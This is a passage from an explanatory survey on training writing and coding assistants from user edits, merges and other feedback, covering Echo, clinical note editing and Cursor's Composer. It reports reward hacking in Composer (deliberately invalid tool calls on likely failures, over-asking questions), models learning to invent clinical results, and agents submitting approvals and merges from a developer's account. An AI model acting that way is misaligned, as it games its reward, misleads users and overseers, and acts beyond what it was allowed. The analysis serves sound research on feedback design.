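The second term penalises moving far from the original model. Many cost models may fit the log about equally well, and f̄ is a cautious version that takes the highest cost any of them predicts for a given draft. The caution is necessary because the log contains only the original model's drafts. A one-line email might wrongly get a low predicted cost just because no logged user ever had to correct one, and reinforcement learning would then train the model to write such emails.

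### When each signal works

Training a model to imitate edited text works well when users often correct drafts fully. Suppose the probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal text in a single edit is always at least γ. Misra and colleagues prove that the gap between the edited versions and the ideal is then at most 1 − γ times the gap between the original drafts and the ideal. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the gap remains, but if γ is 0.1, up to nine-tenths may remain. Collecting more edits of the original model's drafts doesn't reduce the remaining gap, because the new model is learning to imitate partly corrected text. Releasing the new model, collecting edits of its drafts and training again reduces it further. With γ at 0.3, five such rounds would reduce the gap to at most 17% of its original size (0.7⁵), ignoring errors from limited data.

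Training on preferences for the edited version over the draft suits users who only partly improve a draft, since a half-corrected email is still better than the original. But the logged pairs must be varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. If every pair is about greetings, the log provides no evidence about how to handle an apology.

Training on how much users edited each draft is the best choice when that amount is easy to predict, for example because it depends mostly on a few features such as length and formality. The original model must also sometimes write nearly ideal drafts, or the log will contain no examples of drafts that needed little editing.

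The results for imitation and preferences depend on an assumption about users, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user changes y to y′, and π* for the ideal model, meaning the one with the lowest edit cost after the penalty for moving away from the original. The assumption is that:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

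If the ideal model would write the "Sorry" email four times as often as the "Unfortunately" one, users must change "Unfortunately" to "Sorry" four times as often as they make the reverse change.

Real edits often go in only one direction. Users change "recieve" to "receive" and almost never the reverse, but the equation requires some reverse edits unless the ideal model has no chance of making the mistake. This violation is probably harmless, because training still favors the better spelling. But it shows that the assumed user can be very unlike a real person. The user in Misra and colleagues' example, who satisfies the equation, either writes the best possible text or picks a text at random, even if the draft was already the best.

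A more serious problem is that the ideal model is defined by how much editing its drafts need. Suppose half of all users want a 50-word paragraph of background in a certain kind of email, and half don't. Users who don't want it delete it 80% of the time, because that takes a second, but users who want it and don't get it add it only 10% of the time, because writing it takes minutes. On average, users then delete 20 words from a draft that has the paragraph and add 2.5 words to a draft that doesn't. Training on any of the three signals would teach the model to leave the paragraph out, although users are evenly divided. Edits can also mislead a trainer when they depend on facts the model never had, such as a price agreed by phone.

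### A test with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preferences on Gao and colleagues' summary and email tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated two kinds of user with the same hidden preferences. A thorough editor applied every part of a preference, such as "brief", "bullet points" and "parallel structure", while a partial editor applied a random selection of the parts each time. This produced four logs, two for summaries with 20,000 records each and two for emails with 10,000 each.

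After training, each model wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor, regardless of which kind of editor had produced its training log. The table gives the average edit cost, the edit distance in words divided by the length of the draft. "Both losses combined" means maximising the preference objective plus a weighted imitation objective.

| Method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
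|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Picking a model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation, or training directly on the edited outputs, were consistent with the mathematical analysis. On summaries, imitation reduced editing by over 40% with thorough editors and by almost nothing with partial ones. With partial editors, training on preferences worked better than imitation on both tasks.

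The theory doesn't explain why preference training on thorough editors' summaries produced a model worse than no training. Misra and colleagues found that DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to produce models that repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. One would expect this kind of failure if training had moved probability to texts that nobody had judged. For all methods, the team cut off any draft that began repeating itself, so the costs in the table are lower than they would have been otherwise. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because an average above 1 means that some drafts were too short.

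Large edits may also be hard to learn from because the two versions differ in many ways. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the parts of a response that they liked and disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each step produced a preference pair in which only one part had changed. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs that contrasted the response with a complete rewrite. Users of a writing assistant don't annotate their edits, but a log that stores successive versions of a document could supply similar pairs.

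With thorough editors, combining the two losses cut the amount of editing that summaries needed by more than three-quarters, a far larger gain than from either loss alone. The imitation term may help by preventing the edited version from becoming less likely. But the combination did not help on emails with partial editors. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose the wrong weight for the imitation term. They selected settings by how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits. Partial editors leave those edits unfinished, so this test favours models that reproduce unfinished work.

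No one ran the third method, so its comparison with the others is based only on mathematics. The cautious cost model requires searching over every cost model that fits the log, which is impractical for large models. Misra and colleagues also left reinforcement learning out of the experiment because it was hard to implement.

### Picking among trained models during use

No method is best in every column of the table, and a company can't know in advance which column will apply to it. Misra and colleagues therefore keep all three trained models and choose among them while the assistant is in use. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine while losing as little as possible on the others.

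The system first tries each model once. In every later round t, it computes a score for each model and uses the one with the lowest:

score = average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

N is the number of times the system has used that model. The second term is an allowance for uncertainty, which is large for a model with few trials and shrinks as N grows. The constant α was 150, roughly the average edit cost of the untrained model before dividing by length. Suppose that by round 100 the system has used three models as follows:

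| Model | Times used | Average edit cost | Allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| B | 14 | 120 | 86 | 34 |
| C | 5 | 200 | 144 | 56 |

The system uses A again. If it had tried B only eight times, B's allowance would be 114 and its score 6, so the system would use B to check whether its high average was bad luck.

This method was never the best in any column of the results, because it spends some of its 200 rounds on worse models, but it was never far behind. Misra and colleagues report that its largest shortfall against the best method was 0.159, which is practically tied with the 0.161 for the combined losses. They have stronger evidence that picking is safer than imitation or preferences alone, whose largest shortfalls were 0.58 and 0.87. The pattern was much the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user during the test.

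In a real product, the company must keep several models running. Someone who asks for four drafts a day would need 50 days to get through 200 rounds, so it would make more sense to pool the choice across many users.

### Echo: finding out what the developer wrote instead

When a developer rejects a completion, what they write in its place can be a good example for the model to imitate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent finds such examples for its coding assistant, CodeBuddy.

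Echo treats the code before and after the cursor as two fixed anchors and follows the text that grows between them. It stops when the developer moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, and takes whatever is between them at that point. The method works whether she accepted the suggestion, edited it or ignored it. A simple case might look like this:

| Stage | Code |
|---|---|
| Before the cursor (first anchor) | `def mean(xs): return` |
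| After the cursor (second anchor) | `print(mean(scores))` |
| Suggestion | `sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| Between the anchors when she leaves | `sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0`, followed by a new function, `median` |
| Training target | `sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` |

The recovered text is usually too long to be a good suggestion, because the developer kept working after finishing the line. A second language model therefore cuts it down to one logical unit that a person could check in seconds. Dong and colleagues say this model doesn't change the logic of the code, but they report no test of how often it does.

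Another model then filters the samples. It removes code that contains syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns. It also assesses whether the context called for code at all, and discards the sample if the developer's behaviour doesn't match that assessment. This removes noise, but it limits the training data to cases where the two match.

Finally, the team adjusts the mix of training samples. It includes one empty sample, where the right suggestion is nothing, for every ten that contain code, because a higher proportion made the model offer suggestions too rarely. It uses fewer trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and fewer very long ones, but more of medium length. It also reduces the number of edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, to exclude pasted blocks. Some of those edits probably contain the project-specific knowledge that Dong and colleagues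 most want the model to learn.

The main training set had 50,000 samples. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud who each triggered 273 requests a day, so 50,000 is less than 2% of one day's requests. The training is plain supervised fine-tuning of a model with 6.7 billion weights. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction is valuable because it exposes gaps in the model's knowledge, but their training objective doesn't use the rejected or edited suggestion. Echo uses only the first of the three signals.

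That may be a reasonable choice for code. Developers have to make their programs run, so they are more likely to finish their edits than someone editing an email. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may still be a quick hack and that their filters don't reliably catch this.

### How much Echo's figures prove

Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The generation rate, which is the share of code in a session that the assistant wrote, rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. For users outside the company, the new model had a higher acceptance rate than the old one (37.6% versus 25.0%) and a higher generation rate (40.6% versus 36.1%). In a separate test on Python, enlarging the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 samples mostly increased the overlap between the model's output and reference code.

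GitHub's experience with acceptance rate contradicts Dong and colleagues' claim that acceptance and generation rates are "un-gamifiable". According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by withholding suggestions. If the generation rate includes accepted code that the user later deletes, it has the same weakness as Codeium's characters per opportunity.

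Judging by Echo's own figures, its suggestions seem to have become fewer or shorter. At a generation rate of 35.2%, the assistant wrote 0.54 characters for every character that developers typed by hand (35.2 / 64.8). At 38.3%, it wrote 0.62, or 14% more. But the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms, and accepted code should have risen by about as much if the number and length of suggestions had stayed the same. So the assistant must have made fewer suggestions for each character typed by hand, or developers must have accepted shorter ones, for a combined reduction of about 18% (1.14 / 1.39 = 0.82). The same calculation for outside users gives 19%.

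Both figures rose at Tencent, unlike in the filter test by de Moor and colleagues, so withholding suggestions probably doesn't explain the gain on its own. The two figures are harder to game when reported together. The generation rate is the better guide to the size of the gain, and by that measure Echo improved by three percentage points rather than ten.

It is harder to say how much of this came from training on developers' code, because the five-month series has no control group. The team was changing the extraction, truncation, filtering and mixture throughout, and the developers, their projects and the editor may have changed as well. The design of the editor alone can have a large effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes a randomised test in which both groups used the same model. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions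 when the editor stopped showing them suggestions they had already ignored.

Microsoft's teams randomly assign equal numbers of users to the old and new versions and run most tests for at least a week. They count accepted characters that the user hasn't reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. They don't release a model just because one metric improves, since a gain on one can hide a loss on another. A similar test of Echo would need a third group of users, whose model had learned from 50,000 pieces of ordinary code, cut to the same lengths as Echo's training samples and mixed with the same number of empty ones. Without that group, it would be unclear whether the gain came mainly from teaching the model to make short, readable suggestions, which doesn't require any record of what users did.

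Databricks, a data-processing company, has published a live comparison for a related method. Its Quick Fix tool suggests repairs when a user's code fails. Banchik, Chi and colleagues explain in *The Power of Fine-Tuning on Your Data* that the company logs the code that caused the error and the code in the same place the next time it runs successfully. The successful run is a check that Echo's recovered code lacks. The team drops records in which the code didn't change, since the user must have fixed the problem elsewhere, and records in which it changed so much that the user probably rewrote it.

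The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn the failing code into the working code. In a live A/B test, Databricks employees accepted the trained model's fixes 1.4 times as often as those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The untrained Llama had performed worst of the models tested, so the training clearly mattered. But the trained model was twice as fast as GPT-4o, and some of the extra acceptances may have come from fixes that arrived before users had repaired the code themselves. The training data also came from the company's own employees, so the result is evidence that a model can learn one organisation's habits and table names, but weaker evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

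## Edits that a model should not imitate

Suppose an assistant drafts a hospital discharge summary from a patient's notes. The doctor has just seen a blood test that isn't in the notes, so she adds "Potassium was 3.1 this morning". Her edit is correct and the patient's next doctor may need it, but it is a bad training target because the model gets only the notes as input during training and can't infer the potassium level from them.

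An edit like this is ungrounded because nothing in the model's input justifies it. Adding the name of a drug that the notes mention but the draft left out would be a grounded edit.

Suppose doctors add a potassium result to 60 of every 100 summaries. A model that imitates the edited versions can learn that summaries usually contain a potassium result, but not the right value for each patient. It minimizes its training loss by giving a potassium sentence a probability of 60% and dividing that probability among common values. It will then write plausible results for new patients without having seen any of their tests.

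Training on preference pairs has the same effect, because the pairs mark the version with the result as better. Penalizing the model for each word that doctors edit can also reward invention. If the draft leaves out the five-word sentence, doctors add it 60% of the time, for an average of 3 edited words. If the draft always includes the sentence with an invented value, 60% of doctors correct one word and 40% delete all five, for an average of 2.6. Inventing the result therefore brings a smaller penalty even if the value is wrong every time, and the penalty shrinks further if any doctor misses the error.

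Related experiments on facts missing from a model's memory support the same conclusion. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models on questions they had to answer without any documents. Models learned new facts slowly, and the more of them they learned, the more false answers they gave. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on held-out questions fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93% as the model learned new facts, but stayed stable when the researchers left those facts out. This is only indirect evidence about edits, where the missing information belongs in the input.

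### How common ungrounded edits are

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in clinical notes. Several of the researchers worked at Abridge AI, whose software drafts such notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. They analysed the diagnosis and treatment plan section of notes from 30,000 anonymised encounters across more than 50 specialties, and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit.

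A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked a random 20 and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate of 45.6%. With so few notes checked, the share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes the model didn't flag. Despite this uncertainty, ungrounded edits are clearly too common for a trainer to ignore.

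### Sorting the edits and undoing some of them

One edited note can contain both a correction worth learning and a lab result that isn't. Jeong and colleagues therefore split each diff by purpose, into what they call atomic edits. A language model, GPT-5.5, finds these edits and labels each one in three ways:

- Clinical or non-clinical: a clinical edit changes the medical content, for example by correcting an error or making a diagnosis less certain. A non-clinical edit changes only style, format or organisation.
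- Grounded or ungrounded: the label applies only to clinical edits.
- General or personal: most clinicians would make a general edit (the paper calls it "global"), while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

Suppose the draft is "Patient had pneumonia and received antibiotics" and the doctor changes it to "Pt had pneumonia and received vancomycin. Potassium was 3.1 this morning."

| Atomic edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General? | Keep as a target? |
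|---|---|---|---|---|
| "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin", which is in the notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the potassium result | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Patient" becomes "Pt" | No | Not applicable | No | Only under the looser filter |

The looser filter undoes ungrounded edits, and the stricter one also undoes personal edits. Undoing an edit means removing text the doctor added, restoring text she deleted or putting back the original wording. The looser filter's target is "Pt had pneumonia and received vancomycin." A language model then repairs any broken sentences, although results barely changed when the team skipped this step.

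Personal edits may help adapt an assistant to one clinician, but they conflict with each other in a model that everyone shares. They are also often hard to identify. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of AI drafts, they added hedging more often than they removed it, which suggests that the drafts generally hedged too little. But the pattern varied by specialty and by the company that supplied the drafts. If a doctor changes "pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia", she may be correcting an overconfident draft, or she may just be more cautious than her colleagues. She may also have noticed something while examining the patient that isn't in the notes, which would make the edit ungrounded.

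### What happened to three trained models

Because no public dataset of real clinician edits exists, Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic one from the hospital records in MIMIC-III, a public research database. Three small open models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of a clinician's summary of the same stay. The details it added therefore came from clinicians, some of whom knew things that weren't in the notes.

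The team trained each model to imitate the edited versions. The table gives two of the six main measures. Accuracy is a score from 1 to 5 for whether the notes support the summary. Agreement runs from 0 to 1 and compares the medical terms in the summary with those in the clinician's own version.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Trained on raw edits | Trained without ungrounded edits |
|---|---|---|---|
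| Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | 2.32 | 2.14 | 3.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B, agreement | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy | 3.39 | 1.94 | 3.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 2.92 | 1.95 | No exact figure |
| Llama 3.1 8B, agreement | 0.29 | 0.36 | No exact figure |

With raw edits, all three models agreed more with clinicians but were less faithful to the notes. A company that measured only agreement would have seen a clear improvement and released a model that invents clinical details. With the ungrounded edits removed, Gemma and Qwen kept over 90% of their gain in agreement. Qwen's accuracy returned almost to its original level, and Gemma's rose well above it. Llama also agreed more with clinicians after filtering, with little or no loss of accuracy.

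Length can't be the main cause of the fall in accuracy, although longer summaries do give a model more chances to be wrong. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on filtered edits. The model trained on filtered edits therefore wrote twice as much as the untrained one, yet it was nearly as accurate.

A further test with Qwen removed only some of the ungrounded edits. Accuracy was 2.40 with half of them removed, 2.72 with three-quarters removed and 3.32 with all removed, while agreement hardly changed. Jeong and colleagues conclude that ungrounded edits contribute little to agreement. This result is partly due to how they measured agreement, because they had deleted unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries used for this comparison. The steady rise in accuracy is more informative because it suggests that even an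 imperfect filter helps.

Training on summaries that the clinicians wrote without an AI draft also made all three models less faithful to the notes. The problem can therefore arise whenever the person writing the training target knows things that the model doesn't, whether or not they are editing a draft.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries with the untrained model's for 10 hospital admissions, with three judging each pair. The model trained on raw edits was less faithful to the notes than the untrained model in 8 of the 10. The model trained without ungrounded edits was less faithful in only 1, with 6 ties. Ten admissions is a tiny sample, but a drop from eight losses to one is hard to attribute to chance. The model trained under the stricter filter lost in 4 and won in 5, so it isn't clear from this comparison whether removing personal edits helps.

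### How well the filter works

The filter is only as accurate as GPT-5.5's labels. In distinguishing clinical from non-clinical edits, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on 75% (18 of 24). In distinguishing grounded from ungrounded edits, it agreed with them on 78% for Gemma's drafts, 80% for Qwen's and 75% for Llama's. In distinguishing general from personal edits, it agreed with them on 52% (13 of 25), about as often as random guessing would have, because the sample contained nearly equal numbers of edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled general and personal. The experts themselves agreed unanimously on only 64% of these edits.

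This may explain the stricter filter's mixed results. For Qwen and Llama, it produced the best accuracy scores but lost some of the gain in agreement, probably because it undid useful edits that GPT-5.5 had wrongly labelled personal.

GPT-5.5 also filtered the same edits it had simulated, and a model's own edits may be unusually easy for it to sort. When the team used Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered to 2.85, compared with 3.32 under GPT-5.5, and Gemma's reached 2.68, compared with 3.16. Opus may be worse at this task, or GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage with its own edits. In both cases filtering still beat training on raw edits, but the size of the benefit depends on the filter.

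### Real edits are smaller

Earlier clinical research treated clinicians' edits as correct targets. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained a small model on 70 notes that seven doctors' practices had edited during their work. The method raises the probability of words the user kept or added and lowers the probability of words the user deleted or changed. If a user added an unsupported lab result, the method would train the model to write it.

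Many of the edits were probably safe to imitate. In one example, the draft listed only "Fish oil" and the user added the dose, which the doctor had stated in the recorded conversation. But the main scores measured overlap with the edited notes, and a model can raise its overlap with clinicians' text while becoming less faithful to its input, as happened in the later experiment. Yao and colleagues warned that trainers would need to separate edits that fix errors from those that might only reflect personal preferences, but they didn't discuss correct edits that the model could not have made.

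Their data also suggests that real edits may do less harm than the simulated ones in the later experiment. Real users changed about 6% of the tokens in Yao and colleagues' notes, while the simulated edits nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly compress and reorganise AI drafts. These notes came from patient visits, and discharge summaries may need more additions, but the difference in edit size is still large.

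Llama simulated about 25 edits per note, roughly seven of them ungrounded. In the real corpus, fewer than half of the notes are estimated to have any ungrounded edits. Some of the simulated edits may also have looked ungrounded only because the database lacks notes that the clinicians had. Training on real edits might therefore cause less invention, but it would probably still cause some, since Qwen was still noticeably less accurate when only a quarter of its ungrounded edits remained.

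### Design decisions and workarounds in code

Developers also act on information that isn't in the model's input. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) recorded 19 developers at one company as they worked on 33 tasks with a coding agent. In 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking for a correction, they supplied knowledge the agent couldn't get from the task description or its surroundings. Referring to a version number, one developer told the agent, "Usually we don't set an upperbound". If he had deleted the upper bound himself, the log would show the change without the reason.

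By the clinical definition, that edit is ungrounded, but it may still be a good training target. The potassium result applies to one patient on one morning, while the team's rule about version numbers will probably apply to its next project too. A model trained on that team's edits can learn the rule and use it correctly. Databricks' model seems to have benefited from this kind of knowledge. A filter that undid every ungrounded edit would discard much of what Tencent built Echo to collect. The same rule could be wrong for other companies, so a trainer has to know whether the missing information will stay true and to whom it applies.

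Temporary workarounds fail the first of these tests. Suppose a developer changes `timeout=30` to `timeout=120` because a supplier's server is slow this week. The code runs, and she moves to another file. Echo would then record the new value as her final answer. A model that is trained on many such edits may learn to write long timeouts everywhere.

No published experiment seems to have tested workarounds as training targets. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, drawn from 53,600 edits by 1,141 developers. The researchers gave models an AI completion and the developer's first edit, and asked them to predict her final code. On 15 test problems that the researchers wrote, large models not trained on the edits often undid the developer's change, which accounted for 71% of their errors. Small models trained on the edits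 tended to stick too closely to her change, and in 26% of their errors they left the code exactly as she had left it. A model that does this would probably preserve a workaround as readily as a real correction.

Training helped least with edits that changed what the code does, although these made up 56% of the total. Liang and colleagues suggest that the meaning of code is harder for models to learn than its syntax. Another possible reason is that such edits more often depend on decisions missing from the model's input.

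A company could catch some workarounds by checking the file again a month later and discarding edits that the developer has since reversed. Most edit histories in Liang and colleagues' data are too short for this, with a median length of about 50 minutes. Waiting also makes the training data older, and a workaround that everyone forgot to remove would still pass the check.

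## Merges, reverts and tests as feedback for coding agents

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a password-reset page. The agent reads the project, changes ten files, runs the tests and opens a pull request. If she had written the same code herself with an inline completion tool, the tool might have logged hundreds of acceptances and rejections. The agent's log may contain only one decision, to merge or close the pull request, plus some weaker evidence from before and after that decision.

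| Signal | Usual delay | Who judges | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Seconds to minutes | A program, using tests that people or the agent wrote | Anything the tests don't check, such as readability |
| Follow-up message | Minutes to an hour | The user | Users who fix the problem themselves or give up |
| Edits kept or undone | Minutes to weeks | The user or a colleague | Bad code that nobody has looked at |
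| Review comments | Hours to days | Reviewers | Pull requests that nobody reviews |
| Merge or closure | Minutes to weeks | Anyone with permission, often the person who asked for the change | The reason, and any repairs a reviewer made first |
| Revert | Days to months | Whoever finds the problem | Faults that someone repairs without a revert |

### One bad file among ten

Suppose nine of the ten files in an agent's pull request are fine, but the tenth, a database script, would delete every user's saved settings. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, closes the pull request without merging it. If a merge scores 1, a closure scores 0 and maintainers merge 70% of the agent's pull requests, this one scores 0.7 below average. The simplest training method applies that −0.7 to everything the agent wrote, so it makes the nine good files less likely as well as the bad one.

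The credit assignment problem is the problem of finding out which part of a long piece of work caused the result. With enough data, errors in assigning credit average out. Suppose each file independently has a 96.5% chance of being good, and maintainers merge a pull request only if all ten files are good (0.965¹⁰ is about 0.70). A good file then ends up in a merged pull request 73% of the time, so its average reward is about 0.03 above the overall average, while a bad file's is 0.70 below. But because each individual result for a good file is either 0.3 above the overall average or 0.7 below it, the trainer needs about 300 examples of similar good files before the 0.03 advantage is as large as the noise in their average reward.

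More specific feedback would help. If the maintainer comments on the database script, or deletes it and merges the rest, the log shows which file was at fault. A reward based on persistence could then penalise the script and credit the other nine files. If she closes the whole pull request without commenting, none of the ten files persists, so the reward would treat them all alike.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trains its agent model, Composer, on simulated coding tasks. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in a run, including the summaries the model writes for itself when a task no longer fits in its context. The model attempts each task several times, and comparing the attempts helps avoid penalizing it because a task is hard. Training on real use, as in RLinf's design, lacks this comparison.

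### Training Composer on live use

In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was also training Composer on users' reactions, a method it had first used for Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Each training cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
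2. Its software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. This is to catch any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

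The cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and the team needs large batches to see progress.

Such a short cycle limits which signals Cursor can use. Most users currently react to an edit within an hour, which is soon enough, but decisions on pull requests often take longer. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found a median of less than an hour for OpenAI's agent Codex, but 9 hours for Cognition's Devin and 13 for GitHub's Copilot. If someone reverts a change after two weeks, Cursor could have released 67 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a complete result.

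Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals, starting rates or test length, and it doesn't define persistence or explain how Cursor identifies a dissatisfied message. Chance is probably not the main concern. If 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, the new rate is 81.8%, and fewer than 4,000 independent edits in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Edits by the same user aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but Cursor has a lot of traffic.

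It is harder to tell whether the new version did more useful work. Persistence, like acceptance rate, can rise because the model attempts less, and the post doesn't report how many tasks Composer completed. Some users may also have complained less because they waited less.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that Cursor's software carries out. At first, Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Because discarded examples could not bring a negative reward, Composer learned to write invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

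Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An ordinary attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. The broken call has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Composer probably learned to make broken calls indirectly, as Tab learned to stay silent, because training made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they earn −1 like any other failure, an ordinary attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

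In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −2 if she undoes it. An edit with a 60% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, is better.

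Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, and Cursor wanted Composer to do it. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, Composer still had an incentive to ask no matter how rarely it edited. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't say how. One possibility is a penalty of 0.3 for each question. The edit above, at −0.2, would then be better than asking, but an edit with only a 50% chance of being kept, at −0.5, would still be worse.

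Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

Both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users' annoyance can correct the model only if it affects the reward, and Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so annoyance at those calls had no effect. Cursor's staff had to find the faults and change the rules.

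Still, live users provide evidence that a simulation can't. People who keep getting questions instead of code will complain or switch to another model, and the company can investigate. But developers can also catch bad habits in simulated training. Cursor found Composer leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such behaviour. The argument that users are unforgiving is weakest for faults they don't notice. If Composer learned to write code that looks right but fails a month later, its edits would persist and few users would complain in time.

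### Who merges an agent's pull request

Much of the public evidence on merges comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests that ends in August 2025 and covers only projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The agents have changed a lot since then, so the patterns in these studies are more useful than the exact rates.

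Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that 71.5% of the coding agents' pull requests they studied had been merged. Documentation changes were merged most often (84%), followed by changes to automated checks (79%) and build settings (74%). The rate was 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Differences in task explain little of the gap between agents, since even among bug fixes, Codex had 82% merged and Copilot 42%.

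Who merges the pull request is a better clue. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes from a later version of AIDev. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally open pull requests under the account of the person running them, while Copilot and Devin use a bot account. The last column of the table gives the share of merged performance fixes that the person running the agent merged.

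| Agent | Pull requests, all tasks | Merged | Merged by the person running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 81% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 95% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 84% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | None recorded |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | None recorded |

A developer who merges her own agent's work already wants the change and doesn't have to persuade anyone else. She can also discard bad work before opening a pull request, which raises the agent's merge rate. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt 100 tasks and do 60 well. One agent's developer discards 35 of the 40 failures, opens 65 pull requests and merges 60 of them, for a merge rate of 92%. The other agent opens a pull request for every task, so its merge rate is 60%.

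Whether users merge the fixes themselves can't fully explain merge rates. Only 42% of Cursor's performance fixes were merged, compared with 50% of Copilot's, even though Cursor users merged nearly all of that 42% themselves.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the submitter was also the merger for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. They estimate that an agent pull request's odds of being merged are 5,419 times as high when the submitter is also the merger. An estimate that large is probably partly circular, because an unmerged pull request has no merger to compare with the submitter.

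An approval or merge made from a person's account may not have been that person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology startup and found that agent sessions had submitted all 86 pull request approvals from the lead developer's account. They also issued 262 of the account's 317 merges and set up automatic merging for another 24. Anyone who treated those merges as human feedback would mostly be training on agents' decisions.

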